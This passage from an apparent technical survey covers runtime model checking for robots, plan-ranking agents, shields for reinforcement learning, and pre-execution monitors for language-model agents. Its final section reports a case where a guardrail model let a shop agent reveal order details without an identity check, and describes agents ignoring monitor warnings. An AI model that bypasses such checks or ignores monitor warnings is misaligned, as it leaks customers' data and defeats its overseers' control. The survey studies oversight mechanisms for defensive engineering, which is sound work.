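Robots have less time to compute a new strategy than phones do. Before Chandler and colleagues built their robot, an earlier system planned overtaking manoeuvres on a busy road in a driving simulation. The simulator sent the traffic situation to SPIN, a standard model checker, which updated its model, found a safe path and sent it back. The checking took only about 20 milliseconds, but compiling each new model and exchanging messages between the two programs brought the total delay to about three seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 90 metres in that time, compared with 60 centimetres in 20 milliseconds.

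Chandler and colleagues removed the compilation step by writing a small model checker into the robot's C++ code. The robot runs on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer with one gigabyte of memory. Its LiDAR, a laser scanner, measures the positions of surrounding surfaces about five times a second and returns them as points on a plane.

The robot's only task is to avoid obstacles, and it has no destination. Simple robots turn away from whatever is in front of them and drive on. Since they consider only one action at a time, they can get stuck in a corner, turning back and forth between the walls. Chandler and colleagues wanted the robot to look a few actions ahead without a map or any training data.

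An obstacle in a zone ahead of the robot triggers an invocation. The robot keeps driving while it plans, and begins its first turn when the obstacle reaches a second, nearer zone. If it has no plan by then, it stops.

The model is a tree of 15 states, and its shape is always the same. The robot can drive straight or turn 90 degrees to the left or right, and the branches stand for plans of three lengths:

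- turn once and drive on (two steps);
- turn twice in the same direction and go back the way it came (three steps);
- turn, drive until the next obstacle, turn again and drive on (four steps).

The LiDAR snapshot determines which of these plans are possible. The robot first shifts the points to where they will be relative to it when it reaches the turning point. It then looks for points in a strip of floor to its left and another to its right. If a strip is empty, the robot labels the state at the end of that branch "horizon", meaning the way ahead is open as far as the robot checks. If both strips contain an obstacle closer than a set minimum distance, the robot is boxed in and labels the state for going back. Otherwise, it examines further strips to find out whether it could drive on after moving sideways and turning again.

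The model checker then tests the property

¬(safe U (safe ∧ horizon))

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A state counts as safe if the robot has the room it needs there. The formula comes from linear temporal logic, in which a property must hold on every path and there is no operator for "on some path". Chandler and colleagues therefore state the opposite of what they want: no path stays safe until it reaches a safe state with an open horizon. If the robot is in a corner with walls ahead and to its right, the path "turn left, drive on" refutes this claim. The checker finds the path by depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, and the robot uses it as its plan.

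In the first case study, the robot had to leave a cul-de-sac. Chandler and colleagues ran it 15 times from each of three starting positions with the model checker, and another 15 times from each with a purely reactive controller that plans only one step. They filmed all 90 runs and measured the robot's path up to a fixed line outside the cul-de-sac. The paths were significantly shorter with the model checker. The robot collided three times with the reactive controller and never with the model checker, but this is weak evidence of a difference, because if three collisions fell at random among the 90 runs, all three would be in the reactive controller's 45 about 12% of the time. Planning took between 5.58 and 18.76 milliseconds, and 10.1 on average.

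The second case study was a closed square area containing a free-standing object and a cul-de-sac. Each controller ran twice, for five minutes at a time. The reactive controller went back into the cul-de-sac in both runs and spent 89 seconds there in one and 79 in the other. With the model checker, the robot never re-entered it. In one run it came close three times and needed 12 seconds in total to get away. There were six collisions with the reactive controller and again none with the model checker. With only two runs each, this is more of a demonstration than a measurement, but it did produce plans of every length:

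| Steps in the plan | Number of plans | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 6.6 ms | 14.09 ms |
| 3 | 32 | 7.56 ms | 12.15 ms |
| 4 | 18 | 11.49 ms | 21.62 ms |

All of these times are far below the 100-millisecond deadline that Chandler and colleagues set. Searching 15 states takes hardly any time, so the four-step plans probably take longer because the robot has to sort the LiDAR points into more strips. The model checker itself never needed more than 372 bytes of memory.

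Chandler and colleagues also prove two properties informally. The robot never turns left and then immediately right, or the reverse, so it avoids the usual way of getting stuck in a corner. While it drives straight, no obstacle enters the safe zone around it, which it needs for turning. Both proofs assume that the surroundings are static, that the robot's movements are accurate within a tolerance, and that the LiDAR's errors stay within a known bound.

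The second proof also requires the nearer detection zone to be at least as wide as the safe zone. The robot in the experiments didn't meet this condition, because Chandler and colleagues had made the detection zone narrower to let the robot through tight gaps. The proof therefore doesn't explain why the robot had no collisions in the experiments. The first proof doesn't rule out every trap either. The robot could turn round repeatedly between parallel walls, and in the playground it once made three such plans in a row before getting clear.

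The assumptions about the world are just as important. When the robot is boxed in, it treats the way back as open, which is reasonable only if nothing has moved. The assumption about sensor errors failed in a further test with a second robot and a different scanner. In one of nine runs, that robot avoided something that wasn't there, because the scanner had returned points where there was no surface. Chandler and colleagues suggest ignoring points that disappear between one scan and the next. They also tried to give the robot a destination, but it could not track its position accurately enough, and they concluded that starting afresh would be better than extending this design.

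### Agents that choose from a library of plans

Many autonomous agents choose from a library of plans that programmers have written. A widely used design divides the agent's data into beliefs, the facts it currently treats as true; desires, the plans that currently apply; and intentions, the plans it has begun to carry out. Each plan has a trigger, a condition on the beliefs and a list of actions. When a belief changes, the agent collects the plans whose trigger matches the change and whose condition holds. If several plans qualify, the agent is at a decision point.

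Izzo, Qu and Veres (2016), in *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*, note that Jason, a well-known interpreter for such agents, has no developed method for choosing among plans. They propose a simpler design called LISA (Limited Instruction Set Agent). Jason deals with one event and one action per cycle, so it also has to choose which event and which intention come first. LISA handles all events and intentions in parallel, so it only has to choose among plans. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018) give a fuller account in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*. They show that a LISA agent and its environment form a Markov chain if no two plans share a trigger, and an MDP otherwise. The decision states of the MDP are those in which the agent must choose among several plans.

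The 2018 paper describes two ways of using a model checker while the agent is running:

- **Generating beliefs.** The agent runs a fixed set of queries from its current state, such as the probability of completing the mission, and switches beliefs on or off according to the answers. A new belief can then trigger a plan in the ordinary way.
- **Ranking plans.** When several plans apply, the agent sets the model to its current state, computes each plan's probability of success, and carries out the plan with the highest.

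An agent can use both. In either case the model checker affects only which of the existing plans the agent carries out.

The case study is an uncrewed vessel that searches an area of sea for mines. If it misses spots, it can return to them at once or at the end of the mission. The program has ten plans, and a translator automatically turns it into a PRISM model. The MDP has 270,268 states. On a laptop, PRISM took 38 seconds to build it and 1.9 seconds to compute the minimum probability of completing the mission within 100 steps, which was 0.6357. The Markov chain version has 157,072 states, but it took about as long to build and query.

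The method is practical because the agent builds the model once and then reuses it. Each later decision takes only about two seconds, which is acceptable for a vessel deciding whether to turn back. However, Izzo and colleagues can reuse the model only because its probabilities stay fixed. The designer writes them into the program, including the chance that the sea becomes too rough, and only the starting state changes at runtime. If the weather were worse than the designer assumed, PRISM would have to build the model again. The case study reports only the timings and one probability, and doesn't test whether the vessel completes more missions when it ranks its plans in this way.

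An example in the 2016 paper shows the ranking more clearly. A vessel has to explore two areas, each divided into blocks. Exploring a block uses one unit of fuel, or two in bad weather, and crossing from one area to the other uses one. When the weather turns bad, the vessel can carry on or, if the weather is better in the other area, cross over. For each plan, PRISM computes the probability of completing the mission from the resulting state, and the vessel takes the plan with the higher probability.

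Izzo and colleagues also suggest a shortcut that resembles the small robot's method. The agent gives PRISM the negation of the query, PRISM returns the most probable counterexample first, and the agent carries out its first action. This works for the robot because its model has no random events, so any counterexample is a complete plan. In a model with probabilities, the shortcut can lead the agent to choose the worse plan. Suppose one plan succeeds through a single course of events with probability 0.4, while another succeeds through five different courses with probability 0.15 each. The second plan succeeds 75% of the time, but the agent would choose the first because it contains the most probable single course.

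### Steering a needle through tissue

Lehmann and colleagues apply online synthesis to a flexible needle that has to reach a target in the body without piercing an organ or hardened tissue. They model the needle and the tissue as a timed game, in which actions take time, and use the tool Uppaal Stratego to synthesise a strategy of pushes, rotations and pulls. Sensors track the needle, and if it strays too far from the predicted path, the program updates the model and synthesises a new strategy.

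The initial model may not contain all the dangerous tissue, and the synthesiser treats unknown tissue as safe, so the method's safety depends on detecting danger in time. Tissue deforms over five or six millimetres before it ruptures, and the force on the needle rises steadily during the deformation. When the sensors detect this, or when no strategy exists, the needle retreats along the channel it has already made, which is known to be safe.

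Synthesis took between 0.04 and 6.99 seconds, with an average of about 2.4 seconds. Such delays would be too long for a car, but a needle can usually stop and wait. The needle reached the target in 88% of runs based on randomly generated needle paths and 68% of runs based on paths measured from a real needle. The second figure is lower partly because the geometric model of the needle's motion is imprecise.

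### Strategies, paths and rankings

These systems all consult a formal model at runtime but get very different results from it. The smallest result is a single action. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (Yang and Holvoet, 2022) proposes a decision component for ROS, a widely used software framework for robots. The component derives the robot's beliefs and goals from live sensor data, generates the next decision, and checks the resulting state against the safety rules. This needs very little computation because the component builds only one new state at a time. But because it looks only one step ahead, it cannot detect when a safe action leads to a dead end. Chandler and colleagues set out to fix this weakness. Yang and Holvoet had not yet fully implemented their component when they described it.

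| System | What it updates at runtime | What an invocation returns |
|---|---|---|
| StockPriceViewer | response times, failure rates, number of stocks | a whole strategy |
| Steerable needle | needle position, newly found tissue | a strategy, from which the program picks one plan |
| Small robot | positions of nearby surfaces | one path of two to four steps |
| ROS component (proposed) | beliefs and goals from sensors | one action |
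| LISA | the agent's current beliefs | beliefs about its prospects, or a ranking of existing plans |
| Medical assistance | failure rates of services | a choice among existing services |

A strategy includes a choice for every outcome that the model allows, so the agent can respond to a failed request without running the model checker again. A path covers only one course of events, which is enough for the small robot because every action in its model has a single outcome and a new plan takes about 20 milliseconds at most. If planning took three seconds, as in the SPIN system, the robot would have no plan for that long after a path failed halfway. If the model checker only ranks plans from a library, the best one may still be poor, and the model checker can calculate its low probability of success but cannot improve it.

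These systems handle unforeseen changes better when more of the model comes from measurement. The small robot can handle a new doorway because it has no map and plans around whatever surfaces its scanner detects. The needle program can add newly discovered tissue to its model. By contrast, StockPriceViewer cannot use a provider that its game leaves out, and LISA cannot choose a plan that no programmer has written. Even the small robot is limited by the tree of 15 states its designers gave it. It can plan only right-angled turns, so if the way out of a cul-de-sac lies at 45 degrees, it cannot plan a direct route there.

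## Checking the choices of an unverified decider: online shields

The small robot could make only the kinds of plan its designers had allowed for. Agents that use reinforcement learning have more freedom. Such an agent tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually learns a strategy that earns as much reward as it can find. This strategy may well be better than anything an engineer would have written, but it is usually a neural network, and nothing guarantees that the agent will never choose a dangerous action. The third position leaves the learned agent unchanged and adds a shield to block its dangerous options.

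*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, was among the first papers to combine learning with temporal-logic properties in this way. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), reviews the work that followed. A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. In the first arrangement the agent always makes the final choice, whereas the older Simplex architecture hands control to a verified backup controller.

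The main attraction of a shield is that it needs a model only of what affects safety. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, built a shield for PAC-MAN, an arcade game in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. Whether a ghost catches the player depends only on their positions, so the shield's model can leave out which dots remain, which reduces it from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². The learner can work out how to collect the dots by trial and error.

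Some shields treat the environment as an opponent, as in GR(1) synthesis. They work backwards from the unsafe states, mark every state from which the environment can force a violation, and block any action that might lead to a marked state. If the model is right, this guarantees that no violation occurs. But a drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically, so such a shield may find no safe action. Probabilistic shields instead use a Markov decision process (MDP) and compute how risky each action is.

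### Computing the risks on the way to the next decision

Jansen and colleagues computed these risks for every decision state before the agent started and stored them in a table. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues compute them while the agent is running, and only for the decision states it may reach next. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the extended version of that paper, uses the same method. The method relies on the fact that many agents don't have to decide at every moment. A service robot in a corridor, for example, has nothing to decide until it reaches the far end, so the shield can compute the risks in the meantime.

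The map consists of locations joined by edges. Some locations, such as corners and crossings, are decision locations, and a task is a sequence of edges from one decision location to another. Each state of the MDP records each agent's position, the edges it still has to travel to finish its task, and whose turn it is. A decision state is one in which it is the shielded agent's turn and that agent has no edges left to travel. The other agents also pick a new task when they finish one, but at random, with probabilities that the designers supply.

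Between two decisions, the shield works as follows:

1. The agent picks a task and leaves the decision state. The computation starts at once.
2. The shield builds a small MDP, called a sub-MDP, that begins with everyone's current position. The agent's own moves are fixed until the next crossing, but the other agents may go various ways. The sub-MDP therefore contains many possible decision states for the moment of arrival, each with its own probability.
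3. From each of these decision states, the sub-MDP continues for h more moves by every agent, where h is the horizon.
4. For each task t on offer at the next crossing, a model checker computes val(t), the lowest possible probability of a violation if the agent picks t on arrival. "Lowest possible" means that the agent acts as safely as it can from then on.
5. When the agent arrives, the shield blocks the tasks whose valuations are too high, and the agent picks one of the others.

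The horizon has to be finite because the probability of a collision over an unlimited future is often 1 whatever the agent does, and because errors in the model add up over time. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* recommends a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision locations.

val(t) is an average over all the places where the other agents might be when the agent arrives, and an average can hide a danger. Suppose that another robot will enter the corridor ahead with probability 0.1, and that a collision then follows half the time. The valuation of that corridor is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Once the other robot has turned in, the true risk is 0.5, and if it has gone elsewhere the risk is 0. The shield therefore recomputes the valuations each time it sees another agent make a decision, if enough time remains. This is cheap, because the probabilities in the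 model stay the same and only the starting state changes, so the shield can reuse most of its earlier results.

### How much risk the shield lets through

The shield allows task t if

δ · val(t) ≤ the lowest valuation among the available tasks,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With δ = 1 only the safest task passes, or several if they tie, and with δ = 0 every task does. With δ = 0.5, a task may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. If three tasks carry risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the limit is 0.04 and two tasks remain. If the risks are 0.40, 0.45 and 0.90, the limit is 0.80 and again two remain.

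Since the safest task always passes, a relative threshold always leaves the agent an option. However, it sets no absolute limit on the danger, and in the second case the agent may pick a task that leads to a collision 45% of the time. The designer can instead choose an absolute threshold λ and allow every task with val(t) ≤ λ. In their 2020 paper, Könighofer and colleagues warned that this can block every task. The extended version adds a fallback in which the shield allows only the safest task if none meets the threshold.

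| Risks of the available tasks | Relative threshold, δ = 0.5 | Absolute threshold, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.20 | allows 0.02 and 0.03 | allows 0.02 and 0.03 |
| 0.40, 0.45, 0.90 | allows 0.40 and 0.45 | allows only 0.40, as the fallback |
| 0, 0.001, 0.01 | allows only 0 | allows all three |

The last row shows that when one task is perfectly safe, the relative rule blocks every task with any risk at all. This is odd, because the same rule allows large risks in a dangerous position. The absolute rule is more sensible in both cases. With the fallback, it doesn't cap the danger either, but the designer can tell when no task met the threshold and attach some other response, such as braking or landing, which the 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues mentions.

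Stricter thresholds also reduce performance. In the same review, a simulated drone delivered packages in a wind that sometimes pushed it off course. A shield that allowed no risk made it fly around a building. With risk limits of 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps, it flew between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with the strictest shield or no shield. Jansen and colleagues temporarily lower δ whenever the agent stops making progress, which lets it move again but makes it somewhat less safe.

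The valuations of a task's risk also rest on the assumption that every later choice will be as safe as possible, but the learned agent is free to take any action that the shield allows. In the review's example, the agent chooses four times in a row between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which leads to disaster with probability 0.1. The total risk must not exceed 0.1. The shield allows B every time because the agent could still choose A from then on, but an agent that takes B all four times meets with disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Jansen and colleagues considered assuming the worst about later choices instead, but such a shield may leave the agent with too few options or none.

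### Timings in a game of SNAKE

Both papers on online shielding test the method on a two-player version of the computer game SNAKE. Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors and tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before the other player finishes. A snake that runs into a body loses. The agent has to choose a corridor at every crossing, and the shield uses the model checker Storm to compute the risk of each one.

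The experimenters timed 200 shield computations for each horizon from 10 to 29 steps, with snakes of length 10 and 15. Up to a horizon of 17, every computation took less than a second. At 20, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Near 30, the average exceeded ten seconds and the slowest computations took minutes. The time grows exponentially with the horizon because a longer horizon includes more crossings where either snake can turn.

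The length of the snakes had little effect on speed, which is better evidence for the online method than the speed itself. The number of possible positions grows exponentially with length, since a long snake can bend at many crossings, so a table covering them all soon becomes enormous. The online shield examines only the positions that can follow from the present one.

Both papers also compare these times with the roughly six hours that Jansen and colleagues needed to compute an offline shield with a horizon of 10. That figure is for the largest PAC-MAN maze, with four ghosts, where one processor core made 269,426 calls to the model checker in 19,941 seconds (about five and a half hours), an average of 0.07 seconds per call. The comparison sets the time for one decision in one game against the time for all decisions in another, on a different computer. Jansen and colleagues also simplified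 the problem by treating each ghost separately and combining the results. An online shield that needs a second per decision would use as much computing time after about 20,000 decisions. The offline table is therefore worth computing for an agent that will work in the same maze for years, but it must be recomputed whenever the maze changes.

### What happens when the shield comes off

In the first learning experiment, the shield looked 15 steps ahead. During training, the shielded agent never lost a game by colliding. In 100 games after training, it won 96 with the shield still in place, while an agent that had trained and played without a shield won 54.

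This large gap owes something to the weakness of the learner. The only thing the agent could perceive was the distance to the next apple, so it had no way of learning to avoid the other snake. The extended paper repeats the experiment with neural networks that receive the whole map. One of the agents earned extra reward for winning, which encouraged it to cut off the other snake, a risky manoeuvre. The experimenters trained it in four ways and then played 1,000 games with each version, both with and without a shield:

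| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

Adding a shield to the agent that had trained without one raised its wins from 870 to 913, a much smaller gain than in the first experiment. With the shield on, the agents never lost through a collision, and how they had trained hardly mattered.

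Without the shield, agents that had trained under one did worse and collided more often than the agent that had never had one. This is probably because a shield stops the agent before it makes a mistake, so the agent never receives the penalty it would have learned from. To correct this, the experimenters penalised some agents 100 points for every blocked action, which helped, but not enough. They suspect that penalties for actions that might lead to a collision several steps later are harder to learn from than penalties for the collision itself. A more cautious agent, which earned its reward mainly from apples, showed the same pattern in most versions, though strict penalties reduced its collisions considerably.

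Engineers therefore cannot assume it is safe to remove the shield after training. If the shield fails or responds too late in service, the agent may be more dangerous than one trained without it.

The shield may not finish its analysis before the agent has to act, since *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* gives no upper bound on the computation time. It recommends the method only where the agent can wait and where the average time between decisions is longer than the analysis. If nearly every state is a decision state, the shield has almost no time to compute and the sub-MDP becomes too large. Because the shield looks only a finite number of steps ahead, the agent can also enter a position where every option is dangerous. In the PAC-MAN mazes with three or four ghosts, a shield that looked ten steps ahead could not keep the ghosts from surrounding the player. In the largest maze,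 it raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the agent won no games with or without it.

### Environments that nobody has measured, or that change

All these shields depend on knowing how the other agents behave. Jansen and colleagues learned how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes beforehand. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) let the agent learn the probabilities while it trains. Their method is given which states can follow which, but not how often they do. It counts what happens after each action, turns the counts into a range for each probability, and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes (attempts at the task).

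If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower bound and allows it. The robust shield cannot distinguish a dangerous action from an unfamiliar one, so an agent that always obeyed it would never gather the evidence that an unfamiliar action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores, which it does at 5% of its steps by taking a random action that the shield may have blocked. This helped the agent find better routes in two of the five test environments, but it means that the shield gives no guarantee during training.

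The results vary a good deal between environments. In one where a vehicle collects rewards near a gravity well, an agent without a shield ended up with a strategy that crashed in 99.2% of episodes. The learned shield reduced this to about 4%, close to the 4.5% of a shield given the true probabilities. In a task where one aircraft must avoid another, however, the crash rate was 8.3% with the learned shield and 7.3% without one. The agent had found an imperfect route early and gathered more data about it than about any other, so the robust shield rated that route as relatively safe and kept the agent on it.

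The horizon had a large effect. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier but more rewarding one, each 100 steps long.

| Horizon in steps | Unsafe episodes, two roads | Unsafe episodes, gravity well | Reward, gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

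On the two roads, a shield with a horizon of 75 steps gave 40.1%, the same as no shield. Near the gravity well, each increase in safety reduced the reward. A horizon of 100 steps would be infeasible for the online shield in SNAKE, where 30 steps already took minutes. It is feasible here because the largest environment has only 2,000 states and the shield is updated only once every thousand episodes.

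More frequent updates made the agent safer in only one of the environments. Near the gravity well, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 cut the share of unsafe episodes from 8.2% to 0%, but the agent's reward also fell, from 12.92 to −2.32. The share of unsafe episodes stayed at 0% on the two roads and rose in the other environments, from 7.0% to 12.9% in the aircraft task.

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the probabilities, although unknown, never change. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes a different assumption, because it can also learn which states follow which if it is given a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) moves most of the work back to the design phase, with a proof that covers a family of environments that differ in their unknown values. The shield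 then protects any agent in any of these environments, but the proof does not cover environments outside the family.

Other methods respond to change as it happens. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) infers hidden properties of the environment from recent behaviour and blocks actions according to how uncertain its predictions are. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) forecasts how fast the environment will change and tightens the shield's threshold when the agent is unlikely to adapt in time. The benefit appears mainly in short periods around each change. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) adjusts a driving agent's safety margin to the density of traffic and the agent's remaining risk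 budget. Across four driving tasks, under both steady and changing conditions, the average collision rate fell from 0.0822 to 0.0069, although this is a measured average and not a proven limit.

A change can also break the logical assumptions behind a shield, and new probability estimates cannot fix that. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) instead repair the specification, much as in the bus arbiter example, and synthesise a new shield while the agent waits. In one of their examples, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping could ignite the gas. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two requirements contradict each other. The repaired specification requires pumping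 only when the water is high and there is no methane.

With this method, the agent met the repaired requirements in every test. A fixed shield, which enforced both original requirements where it could and let the agent decide where they clashed, failed every test. The comparison is a little unfair, since the fixed shield was never given the repaired requirements. A fixed controller that Georgescu and colleagues synthesised from the repaired specification also passed every test, but its running costs and penalties totalled 1,018 points, against 765 for the shielded learner. This is good evidence for the third position, because the learner met the same requirements with a lower total.

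Georgescu and colleagues warn that the repair can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or assumptions fail often. Logic alone also cannot determine which requirement to weaken. Weakening the ban on pumping when methane is present would have removed the contradiction too, but they kept the ban because they considered such pumping highly dangerous. If a system is to repair its own requirements in the field, someone must give it such priorities beforehand.

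## Language-model agents, where each tool call is a decision point

Unlike the mine pump's controller, which needs only a few facts that sensors report directly, an agent built around a language model has to act on whatever a customer writes or a web page contains. Its programmers give the model a list of tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up an order, issuing a refund, running a command or moving a robot. A surrounding program finds any tool call in the text the model produces, runs it, and adds the result to what the model reads next. Nothing outside the conversation changes until the program runs the call, so the natural time to intervene is just before it does.

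*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) explains that formally verifying a language model before deployment is impractical because the model's reasoning is opaque, its output is partly random, and its developers keep updating it. Engineers can still observe and check what the model does.

The agent's state is also harder to define than a robot's. The shield in SNAKE worked from the positions of two snakes on a map. A customer-service agent's state includes a long conversation in ordinary language and the contents of the files and databases behind its tools. It may be simple to ask whether the customer has proved her identity, but somebody has to write the code that works out the answer from that state.

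### The check before each call

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe the usual cycle, which comes from computer security. The monitor keeps a state s that records only what the policy needs. When the agent proposes a tool call t, the monitor does the following:

1. It suspends the call.
2. It projects the next state, s′ = Δ(s, t), where Δ is a function that describes what each tool does to the state.
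3. It tests s′ against the policy.
4. If s′ complies, the program runs the call and s′ becomes the current state. Otherwise the monitor blocks the call, keeps s, and returns feedback that the agent can use to try something else.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. In one test, a customer asked to return a camera and gave an order number. A second language model served as the guardrail by judging the agent's output, and it let the agent look up the order and disclose the details without any identity check.

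Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, a tool that turns the policy into a logical formula. Before the agent can look up an order, it must have found the user's account by email, and the order must exist and belong to that user. An SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, checks the proposed call against the record of earlier calls. Agent-C also queries the shop's database, because the order's owner may never have come up in the conversation.

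### Predicting a violation several steps ahead

Checking one call at a time is a poor way to catch danger that builds gradually. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent that puts water on to boil and is then asked to fetch a parcel from the porch. The agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each action is harmless in itself, and a monitor that waits for the rule to be broken reacts too late. ProbGuard instead estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards.

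Most of ProbGuard's work takes place before deployment. An expert chooses predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the state. In the stove example, they are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. These three predicates give at most eight abstract states, and the expert rules out impossible states and moves. ProbGuard then records runs of the agent, translates them into sequences of abstract states, and counts the moves from each state to the next. Of the 184 recorded moves from "stove off, agent in kitchen", 31 led to "stove on", which gives a probability of 16.85%.

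A move that never occurred in the recorded runs may still be possible. ProbGuard therefore normally adds 1 to the count of every move that the expert has not ruled out, so the probability of moving from state i to state j becomes

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all recorded moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of moves allowed from i. The result is a Markov chain. It contains no open choices because the agent's habits are already part of the counts.

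At each decision step, ProbGuard works out which abstract state the agent is in and obtains P_safe, the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from there. It intervenes if P_safe is below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. In one example, P_safe is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt that contains the rule, the current state and the risky move. The agent can ignore this warning. ProbGuard can instead halt the agent.

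Wang and colleagues first tested the method on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. Some traffic laws set a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds once a yellow light and a stop line are ahead. Wang and colleagues handled these laws by adding a countdown to the state. It starts when the law begins to apply, resets if the car complies, and leads to a violation state if it runs out. The monitor then only has to compute the probability of avoiding the violation state.

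The test covered seven scenarios in which a violation occurred. Wang and colleagues also ran the monitor on safe drives in six other scenarios to count false alarms.

| Threshold θ | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The 38.66-second warning is of very little use because, at that threshold, the alarm also went off on every safe drive. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, and the warning came more than six seconds ahead in four of the seven scenarios and less than a second ahead in the other three. The shortest warning, 0.01 seconds, is much shorter than the roughly 100 milliseconds the monitor needs for its calculation.

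The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024:

| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning in the prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

The warnings reduced unsafe outcomes by 65.37% and preserved 80.4% of the original completion rate. Halting at the same threshold reduced unsafe outcomes by 93.60%, but at least 87% of tasks then ended safely but unfinished. Warnings led to fewer unsafe outcomes and more completed tasks than halting at θ = 0.5, presumably because a warned agent can still find a safe way to finish. However, warnings do not guarantee safety, and one run in seven was still unsafe.

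For the household agent, computing P_safe took about 430 milliseconds per decision. Because the chain stays fixed while the agent operates, ProbGuard can also do all the model checking in advance, as with the offline shield for PAC-MAN, and store the value for each abstract state. The monitor then only has to identify the current state and look up its value, which cuts the overhead to less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states.

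The estimate is accurate only if the chain is. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs, too few for the formal accuracy guarantee they derive. In the chain, the future also depends only on the current predicates. If the agent behaves differently after a failed attempt and no predicate records the failure, the estimate will be wrong.

### Learning the model while the agent runs

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) moves the learning to runtime as well. It observes the agent's tool calls, translates each into a move between states of an MDP, and updates the MDP's probabilities. A background process periodically runs the model checker Storm on the latest MDP. The results go to a console, and if a value crosses a set threshold, AgentGuard can run a developer-written response, such as stopping the agent.

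Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. Its states include understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix. From the learned MDP, Storm computes the maximum probability of a successful fix and the minimum expected number of cycles to finish. Koohestani proposes to intervene when the probability is low, and to stop the agent when the expected number of cycles is so high that it must be stuck in a loop.

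A maximum over all strategies describes the best possible agent, not the one that is running. Suppose one tool leads to a fix with probability 0.9 and another with 0.5, and the agent picks the better tool a quarter of the time. The maximum is 0.9, but this agent succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. A low maximum is therefore a good reason to intervene, but a high one is only weak evidence that the agent will succeed. ProbGuard's Markov chain avoids this problem because it models how the agent actually behaves.

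AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Developers have to define the states by hand, and rechecking the whole model can become slow for complex agents. Koohestani reports no measurements of whether AgentGuard makes agents safer.

### When the monitor's facts are uncertain

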